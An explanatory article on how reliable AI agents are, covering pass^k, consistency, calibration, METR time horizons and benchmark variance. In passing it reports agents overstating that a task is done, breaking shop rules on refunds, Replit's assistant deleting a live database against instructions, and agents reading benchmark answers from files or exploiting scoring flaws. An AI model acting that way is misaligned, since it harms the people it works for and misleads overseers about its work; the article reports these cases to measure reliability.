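# How reliable AI agents must be to work on their own in software, medicine and law

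## What does it mean for an AI agent to be reliable?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to their results. One example is a system that reads a program's files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again if a test fails. A chatbot that answers a question in a single reply is not an agent in this sense. *AI Agents That Matter* points out that older AI textbooks used the word for anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, which would include a thermostat.

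Software developers now hand agents whole tasks, including some that would take a skilled person days. Doctors and lawyers trust the same systems with much less. Whether that difference is justified depends in large part on reliability, meaning how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent performs the tasks it is capable of. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI.

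### From a request to an accepted change

Suppose a developer finds that a website lets people log in with the password field empty. She describes the fault in an issue (an entry in the project's list of things to fix) and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent. This coding agent is made by GitHub, which hosts code for many software teams. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent then works in its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, change it, and run automated tests and linters (programs that flag suspicious or untidy code).

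A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The scaffold turns some of the model's text into commands, runs them and feeds the results back. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A new scaffold can therefore change an agent's score even when the model stays the same.

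Once the agent has edited the login code, the change has to pass several checks, meaning any procedures that accept or reject a piece of work. The first is the test suite, in which one test might try an empty password and another might send no password. GitHub also scans the agent's code automatically for security vulnerabilities, for secrets such as access keys, and for outside software components with known flaws. The agent can only put its changes on a separate branch and open a pull request, a proposal to merge that branch into the main version of the code. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* says that these proposals always start as drafts and need approval from someone other than the developer who asked for the work before they can be merged.

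So many checks are needed because an agent can report that it has fixed a fault when it hasn't. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that tells a customer it has booked a flight, when what matters is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Checks can also be wrong. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a test for customer-service agents that compares the database at the end of a conversation with the correct one. They acknowledge that an agent could process a return without the customer's confirmation, against the shop's rules, and still pass. On a later version of the test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result, but the grader marked it as a failure.

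### Capability and reliability

Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. An agent that repairs a login fault in one attempt out of five can repair it, but no team would want to depend on it. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare agents, usually report average success from a single run of each task, which doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds at the same task.

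Take two imaginary agents that both average 80%. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task, every time. Agent B always solves the same 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest. Two measures separate them. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds; the second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

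$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k,$$

and an agent's score is the average over all tasks. With eight attempts per task the two agents look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.99% | 80% |
| pass^8 | about 17% | 80% |

A team can plan around Agent B's failures, but only if it can recognise in advance which tasks the agent will fail, for instance because they all involve the same old payment system. A person can then do those tasks and leave the others to the agent. The team cannot divide the work this way with Agent A, because any task may go wrong on any day.

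Agent A is still useful where a good check exists, because a team can run it eight times and will almost always get an attempt that passes. Researchers in code generation adopted pass@k because they have tests to pick out the working solution. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where the agent gets one attempt per customer and has to get it right.

Nobody can observe $p$ directly, so Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k from repeated runs. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, the estimate is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. For example, if an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 62%. Estimating pass^8 requires at least eight runs of every task.

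Real agents fall between types A and B. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then one of the best models, averaged about 61% on their retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25%. With the same average, a type A agent would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, and a type B agent about 61%. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, reported a similar pattern in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

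*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on an agent's success and pass^k as a lower bound on its consistent performance. It also notes that pass^k is an average over tasks, so it may barely change when an update makes an agent more consistent on some tasks and less consistent on others. A team that relies on one of the tasks that got worse would not see the decline in the score.

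Separate measures of reliability are necessary as long as agents sometimes fail, because two agents with the same average below 100% can differ as much as A and B do. Some people object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues grant this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the old ones become easy.

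METR's time horizon, another measure of capability, is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert would need, so it indicates difficulty rather than how long the agent runs. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Long before AI agents existed, engineers defined reliability as the probability that a system will do its job without failing for a given length of time under given conditions of use. That definition is clear enough for a pump, but Rabanser and colleagues argue that every part of it is unsettled for an agent. It is unclear, for example, whether an agent has failed if it reaches the right result by a forbidden method. The conditions of use are also unsettled, because an agent may meet web pages and requests that nobody listed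 beforehand, and the software around it keeps changing.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, are more confident that the old methods carry over, provided that engineers reinterpret some terms. They hold that a claim of reliability is valid only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and documented evidence, and that changing the model, prompt or tools can invalidate that evidence. Rabanser and colleagues also want formal definitions eventually, but they would rather start measuring before those exist. On either view, saying that an agent is 99% reliable means little without specifying the task, the conditions and the version of the agent.

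Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University divide reliability into four dimensions that recur in the safety standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries.

**Consistency** is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions. In their example of a failure, an airline's agent receives the same refund request five times under the same policy, approving it three times and refusing it twice. One of their measures averages $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on each task. Agent A scores 0.36 and Agent B scores 1. An agent that failed every task every time would also score 1, so consistency is meaningful only alongside a success rate. More consistency is not always better either, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas on every run would be perfectly consistent but not very useful.

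**Robustness** is stable performance when conditions vary in ways that should not matter. An agent is not robust if it books the right flight when asked for one to NYC departing Friday morning, but searches the wrong date when asked for one to New York City on "Friday AM". A database that starts returning its columns in a different order can cause a similar failure.

**Predictability** is how well an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it is right. A team might automatically block any code change in which a reviewing agent is more than 85% confident it has found a bug. If warnings with 90% confidence turn out to be right only 55% of the time, the rule will hold up many sound changes. This agent has poor calibration, meaning that its stated confidence does not match how often it is right. An agent can be well calibrated and still be unhelpful. If it attaches 70% confidence to every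 warning and 70% of them are correct, its confidence is accurate overall, but the team cannot use it to tell which warnings to ignore. Such an agent lacks discrimination, the ability to separate its correct answers from its wrong ones by how confident it is in each. Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and hands the case to a person.

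**Safety**, in the narrow sense used here, means that the harm stays within bounds when an agent fails. Two agents that manage files may each complete 80% of their tasks, but if one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder and the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, the second is less safe. Breaking a rule also counts against an agent even when no harm follows, such as when it skips an identity check and the caller happens to be the account holder.

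Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into an overall score but leave out safety, because the worst harms are rare and an average hides rare events. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent score. They therefore treat safety as a separate constraint, so that a high score on the other dimensions cannot make up for a decline in safety.

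Even their separate safety score should be read carefully, because it combines how often violations happen with how severe they are. The score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity (1) on one task in a hundred therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a minor violation (severity 0.25) on four tasks in a hundred. Anyone choosing between them would want to see frequency and severity separately.

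### Work that a person approves and work that takes effect at once

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. In the login example, the agent is an assistant, and a person reads the proposed change first. Other agents work unsupervised, and their output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues think human review explains how coding assistants became so widespread despite their imperfect reliability. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own.

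Suppose a coding agent proposes 100 changes, 10 of them are faulty, and reviewers catch nine of the ten. The detection rate, the share of the agent's errors that a check catches, is 90%. The residual error, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still pass the check, is 1%, because one faulty change gets through. Without the reviewers, the same agent would have a residual error of 10%. Review takes time, though, so this arrangement is worthwhile only if reading the changes takes less time than writing them would have.

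When a customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a family funeral, no employee checked the answer before he saw it. The chatbot told him that he could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Relying on this answer, he bought a full-price ticket, and the airline refused the refund. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay damages and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A trained employee might well have caught the error. An agent's mistake could have been more serious than the chatbot's, since an agent with access to the booking system could also have issued the refund.

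The same AI agent can take some actions that a person can review before they take effect and others that a person cannot. A coding assistant sold by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database against explicit instructions. Reviewing the assistant's code would have come too late, because the deletion took effect as soon as the assistant ran the command. GitHub prevents one kind of immediate damage by letting its agent write only to a separate branch, so the main version of the code stays unchanged until a person merges the agent's work.

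Human approval is only as good a safeguard as the reviewer's attention. People tend to accept a machine's output when they should question it, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A reviewer who approves everything catches no errors, but the organisation may still believe that somebody has checked the work.

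## Do agents repeat their successes and know when they have failed?

Reviewers could focus on the work that needs checking if agents repeated their successes and reported low confidence when they were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models for both behaviors.

### The Princeton experiment

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Each agent worked on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions with short factual answers, which an agent has to find by browsing the web, reading files and running code. The second is the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service test. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

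Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers set each model's temperature, which controls how random its word choice is, to zero where the model allowed it. They then changed the conditions in three tests. In the first, GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In the second, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout or a server error. The third changed the format of the data, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100.

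Outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all the tasks, where $p$ is the share of the five runs in which the agent succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time. Four successes give $(2\times 0.8-1)^2 = 0.36$, and three give 0.04. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, an error in the first version of this formula gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. Consistency figures from the early preprint are therefore too low.

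Three more scores compare an agent's confidence with its results. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks with confidence of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and succeeds only at the first and third.

**Calibration** sorts the tasks into groups by confidence and measures the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group:

$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1-\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar y_b-\bar c_b|.$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ tasks fall in group $b$, which has success rate $\bar y_b$ and average confidence $\bar c_b$. With four tasks split into two equal groups, the agent averages 85% confidence in one group and 65% in the other, and completes one of the two tasks in each. The gaps between confidence and success are 35 and 15 points, which average 25, so the score is $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$.

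**Discrimination** pairs every success with every failure and measures the share of pairs in which the agent was more confident in the success. This is true of three of the four pairs in the example, so the score is also 0.75. The exception is the success with 70% confidence paired with the failure with 80%. Random confidence would score about 0.5.

**The Brier score**, in the form used here, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. In the example, the score is $1-(0.01+0.64+0.09+0.36)/4 = 0.725$. Rabanser and colleagues use it as their overall measure of predictability because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. An agent can still score well even if its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. One that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time scores 0.84.

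### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The table compares the oldest of the 15 models with two recent ones. The figures for GAIA, and for Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, come from the dashboard. The last two columns show what share of its normal success rate each agent kept under tool faults and under rewording.

| Model and benchmark | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Tool faults | Rewording |
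|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), GAIA | 12.9% | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), GAIA | 33.2% | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), GAIA | 62.8% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

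Averaged over both benchmarks, the success rate rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, while the overall reliability score rose from 0.69 to 0.84. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small gains in reliability. But the two scales are not directly comparable, because even a very weak agent gets a high reliability score. A fairer comparison is that GPT-5.5 closed about 65% of the gap between Claude 3 Haiku and a perfect score for success, and about 48% for reliability. Reliability still improved less than success on this measure, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

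Consistency improved least. Claude 3 Haiku has the highest consistency on GAIA in the table because it failed most questions every time, while GPT-5.5 could answer many more questions but often not on every run. Smaller models were frequently as consistent as larger ones or more so, and the researchers suspect that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Agents were more consistent in which actions they took than in the order they took them. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 for repeating a similar mix of actions across runs and 0.53 for repeating a similar sequence. Its use of resources such as time and money also varied, typically with a standard deviation of about half the average.

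Rewording a request generally lowered agents' success rates more than tool faults did. On GAIA, the 15 agents kept an average of 97% of their normal success rate under tool faults and 82% under rewording, although GPT-5.2 was an exception. The fault test was fairly mild because, in the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one fault in ten remains after all three retries, so agents would see a failure on about 2% of their calls. Some rewordings may also have changed the task slightly. One published example, from a stronger rewording setting than the one used for the main results, changes "3 checked bags" to three bags in total.

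Newer models were better calibrated on both GAIA and τ-bench, meaning their confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, improved only on τ-bench. That gain is uncertain, because an agent that succeeds on 80% of 26 tasks has only about five tasks' worth of failures to compare with its successes. GPT-5.5's Brier score (higher is better here) was 0.844 on τ-bench, only slightly above the 0.837 it would have scored by reporting 79.5% confidence on every task.

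Safety improved as well. GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 6% of the τ-bench tasks, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. GPT-4o labelled the violations from the transcripts and may have mislabelled some.

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. The researchers used one scaffold for each, and other scaffolds could produce different results. They also set the temperature to zero, which may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best success rates. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory and from copies of the benchmark online, and blocked access to both.

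### What poor discrimination costs a reviewer

Suppose an agent produces 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to read 30. She reads the 30 to which the agent assigned the lowest confidence and recognises every error she sees. The number of errors she catches depends on the agent's discrimination, which is how well its confidence scores separate wrong outputs from right ones.

| Discrimination | Errors among the 30 least confident outputs | Outputs she must read to catch 18 of the 20 errors |
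|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no better than chance) | 6 | 90 |
| 0.72 (GPT-5.5 on τ-bench) | about 11 | about 72 |
| 1 (perfect) | 20 | 18 |

The middle row is based on the assumption that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs. Under that assumption, a discrimination of 0.72 nearly doubles the number of errors she finds in a fixed amount of time. It helps much less if she has to find almost all of them, because she must still read about 72 outputs instead of 90.

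Better calibration alone would not help her. Lowering every confidence score by 20 points might correct an overconfident agent, but the outputs would stay in the same order, so she would read the same 30. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with poor calibration can still support this kind of triage if it has good discrimination. The most confident half of its work could go through automatically, and the rest could go to a person. But when they removed the least confident answers on τ-bench, most agents did no better than when answers were removed at random. On GAIA, most gained modestly.

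### The same agent can score differently tomorrow

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much single-run benchmark scores vary by chance. The study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests that check whether a fix works. It ran the whole set ten times for each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

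For each combination of model and scaffold, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with one scaffold. A two-point improvement reported from a single run may therefore be luck. With typical variation, it takes about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 runs for a one-point difference.

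Results on individual tasks vary much more between attempts than the total score does, because lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of the issues on an average attempt. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, averaged 63.5% with the simpler scaffold and solved 49.1% all five times.

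Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a model's output. In one case, Qwen3-32B twice attempted the same issue in the part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked in a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue. In longer tasks, such small differences have more time to grow.

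These three models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current agents. But the problem also affects other models and work other than coding. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the same agent scored 0 on one run of a workflow and 0.679 on another run, even though the software started in an identical state each time.

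### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The strongest evidence on current models comes from a test without agents. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which might differ only in names or layout. Each model answered every question six times, in a single reply and without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

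| Model (2026) | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Part of this drop occurs because even a small error rate adds up over 16 answers. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would give a score of only about 70%. It did much better because it tended to fail the same questions every time. Its chance of getting a question right at least once in four tries was 97.9%, and its chance of getting it right all four times was 97.5%. On this test it behaves almost exactly like the imaginary Agent B. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

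Users would find even the repeated failures hard to foresee. When one of the top 12 models failed in a family of four variants, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. How a model does on one version of a request is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on a near copy. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning did little to prevent them. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 7% for OpenAI's. Hedges in correct answers were not counted, so these figures can't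 show whether a hedge is a useful warning.

The test probably overstates how often models fail on everyday questions, because it includes only questions that at least one earlier model got wrong. It also does not show that models are less reliable than people, because nobody tested people on repeated tries or on the variants. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, slightly below the single-try scores of the top 12 models on the full set.

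### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

Some critics argue that sufficiently capable agents would be reliable anyway, and the formula for outcome consistency partly supports this. An agent with an average success rate of $a$ must score at least $(2a-1)^2$, which is 0.36 at 80% success, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. On Humanity's First Exam, the most accurate model was also the most consistent.

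Rabanser and colleagues compare the argument to the observation that a perfectly accurate classifier is also perfectly fair, which is true but of little practical use. They argue that an imperfect agent's high benchmark score can hide a sharp drop in performance when users word their requests differently, and that separate measures show developers what to fix. In their data, GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many GAIA questions correctly as GPT-5.2, yet its outcome consistency was almost the same.

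The critics' argument is weakest for discrimination, because greater accuracy does not raise the lowest possible discrimination score. An agent that is right 99% of the time makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. If its confidence is no lower on those 100 than on the rest, a reviewer should expect to read about 9,000 outputs to find 90 of the errors.

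## Why do agents fail more often on longer tasks?

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

Under this arithmetic, a small gain in accuracy on each step can multiply the length of task an agent can complete. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. At 99.5% the figure is 138 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that tests made of short tasks can therefore give a false impression of slowing progress.

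The calculation assumes that every step is equally risky, that mistakes are independent, and that the agent can't fix any of them. Real agents violate all three assumptions, sometimes in ways that make long tasks easier than the calculation predicts.

### A constant risk per hour

Steps are awkward to count, since one agent may write a whole program with a single command and another may take fifty. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a model that uses time instead. In his model, an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of a task, where an hour means an hour of a human expert's work. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

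$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. Success halves every time the task grows by $T_{50}$, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. Statisticians call the risk per unit of time a hazard rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, has a hazard of about 1.7% per hour and would complete a quarter of all 80-hour tasks.

Rearranging the formula gives a horizon of $T_{50}\log_2(1/q)$ at any other success rate $q$. For this agent, the 80% horizon is about 13 hours and the 99% horizon is about 35 minutes.

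METR fits a different curve to its data, a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/T_{50})^{b}}.$$

Here every doubling of task length divides the agent's odds of success by the same factor, which $b$ determines. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, $b$ is about 0.86 and each doubling divides the odds by about 1.8. The table compares the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

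| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 35 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 95% | 3 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 80% | 13 hours | 8 hours |
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 25% | 80 hours | 143 hours |

The logistic curve predicts a lower success rate than a constant hazard does on short tasks and a higher one on very long tasks. A ratio of about five between the 50% and 80% horizons is realistic for at least some agents. METR's original figures for GPT-5, relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, were a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

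On either curve, an agent that completes week-long jobs half the time is 99% reliable only on jobs that would take an expert well under an hour. The curves agree exactly at 50%, but the job lengths they give for 99% differ by a factor of three. This is one reason METR publishes no 99% horizon. METR explains that measuring it would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and hard to time people doing them. The result would also depend heavily on the method and on any broken tasks. If a faulty scoring program rejected correct work on one task in a hundred, even a perfect agent would score only 99%.

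METR's 80% horizon is also less reliable than it looks. The logistic curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. In a January note, METR (2026) pointed out that an agent can get a lower 80% horizon by improving at very hard tasks. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, which then predicts more failures on short ones, even if the agent didn't fail those more often.

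### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. The professionals start with no prior knowledge of the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. A colleague who already knew the project might need less time.

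Next, an agent attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR searches the runs for signs that the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring, and human reviewers judge the suspicious cases. Finally, METR fits the logistic curve and finds the task length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

METR counts work as a long task only if it can't be divided into separate short ones. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

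METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
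| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2.3 to 3.6 hours between the two versions of the task set, although the model had not changed, while estimates for GPT-4 fell. Most of these shifts came from the new tasks and from chance, and they made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the estimated horizon doubled every 165 days on the old set and every 131 days on the new one. From 2024 onwards, it doubled every 89 days on the new set, compared with a long-run average since 2019 of about seven months.

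METR published its newest measurements, from a broader set of tests, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks about a working week long, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the week is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, the earlier table would imply an 80% horizon of between 8 and 13 hours. These figures apply to self-contained technical tasks with a checkable answer. Models did worse on METR's new tests of judgment, and their horizons on technology companies' own work are much shorter.

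### How exact are the figures?

METR has the least data on the longest tasks, which matter most for current models. Its January 2026 set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had completed timed attempts for only five, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

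Once agents solve nearly every task in a set, small choices in the analysis start to matter. In March, METR (2026) described a mistake in regularization, a setting that limits how extreme a fitted curve can be. Correcting it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed older ones less. The figures in *Time Horizon 1.1* predate this correction.

METR's analysis also treats the human time for each task as an exact number. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis from late November, lets that number vary. Counting the attempts in which people failed raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because many of those people would have needed longer than the ones who succeeded. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons would shift by a factor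 of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours.

The doubling time is much steadier and moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate. An error that grows with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, who finished them faster than the people on the easier tasks would have. METR's public data can't rule this out.

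The steady trend so far also doesn't settle how horizons will grow from here. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four statistical models to METR's data about equally well, but their predictions differ widely. According to its title, the 80% horizons are also off by an order of magnitude. Cotra's own forecast is a small example of how hard prediction is. In January 2026, when the record was Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, her median guess for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. About five weeks later, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.5's successor.

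### Tasks of the same length are not equally hard

GPT-5 solved most of METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours either every time or never. This contradicts the idea that mistakes strike at random, with the same risk in every hour, because an agent would then have roughly the same chance of success on any two tasks of equal length. GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if its risk were the same in every hour, its chance of success on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%. Six attempts at a task would then have given six identical results at most 7% of the time. METR saw identical results on about two thirds of the tasks.

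The pattern also holds for models other than GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. If the attempts had been independent, with a chance of success that depended only on the model and the task's length, repeated attempts would have all succeeded or all failed in about 60% of the sets. That figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The actual figure was 83%. Something about the task besides its length therefore determines much of the outcome before the agent starts.

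Ord's model can survive this if each task has its own hazard rate. Suppose the rates follow an exponential distribution, so that many tasks carry a low risk per hour and a few carry a very high one. Averaging over all of them gives

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,T_{50}\,e^{-\lambda T_{50}}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{1+t/T_{50}},$$

which is METR's logistic curve with $b=1$. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, close to the ratio for GPT-5. Short tasks fail more often than a single hazard rate would predict because some of them are very risky, and long tasks succeed more often because some of them are fairly safe. Even this mixture is too mild. It would produce six identical results on about 29% of tasks at the 50% horizon, less than half of what METR found, so GPT-5's tasks must have divided more sharply into ones it could do and ones it couldn't. Rerunning an agent after a failure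 therefore helps on fewer tasks than it would if every failure were bad luck.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that, for the AI models in METR's data, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard on average. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 minutes would instead complete 87% of 2-minute tasks and 13% of 30-minute tasks. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

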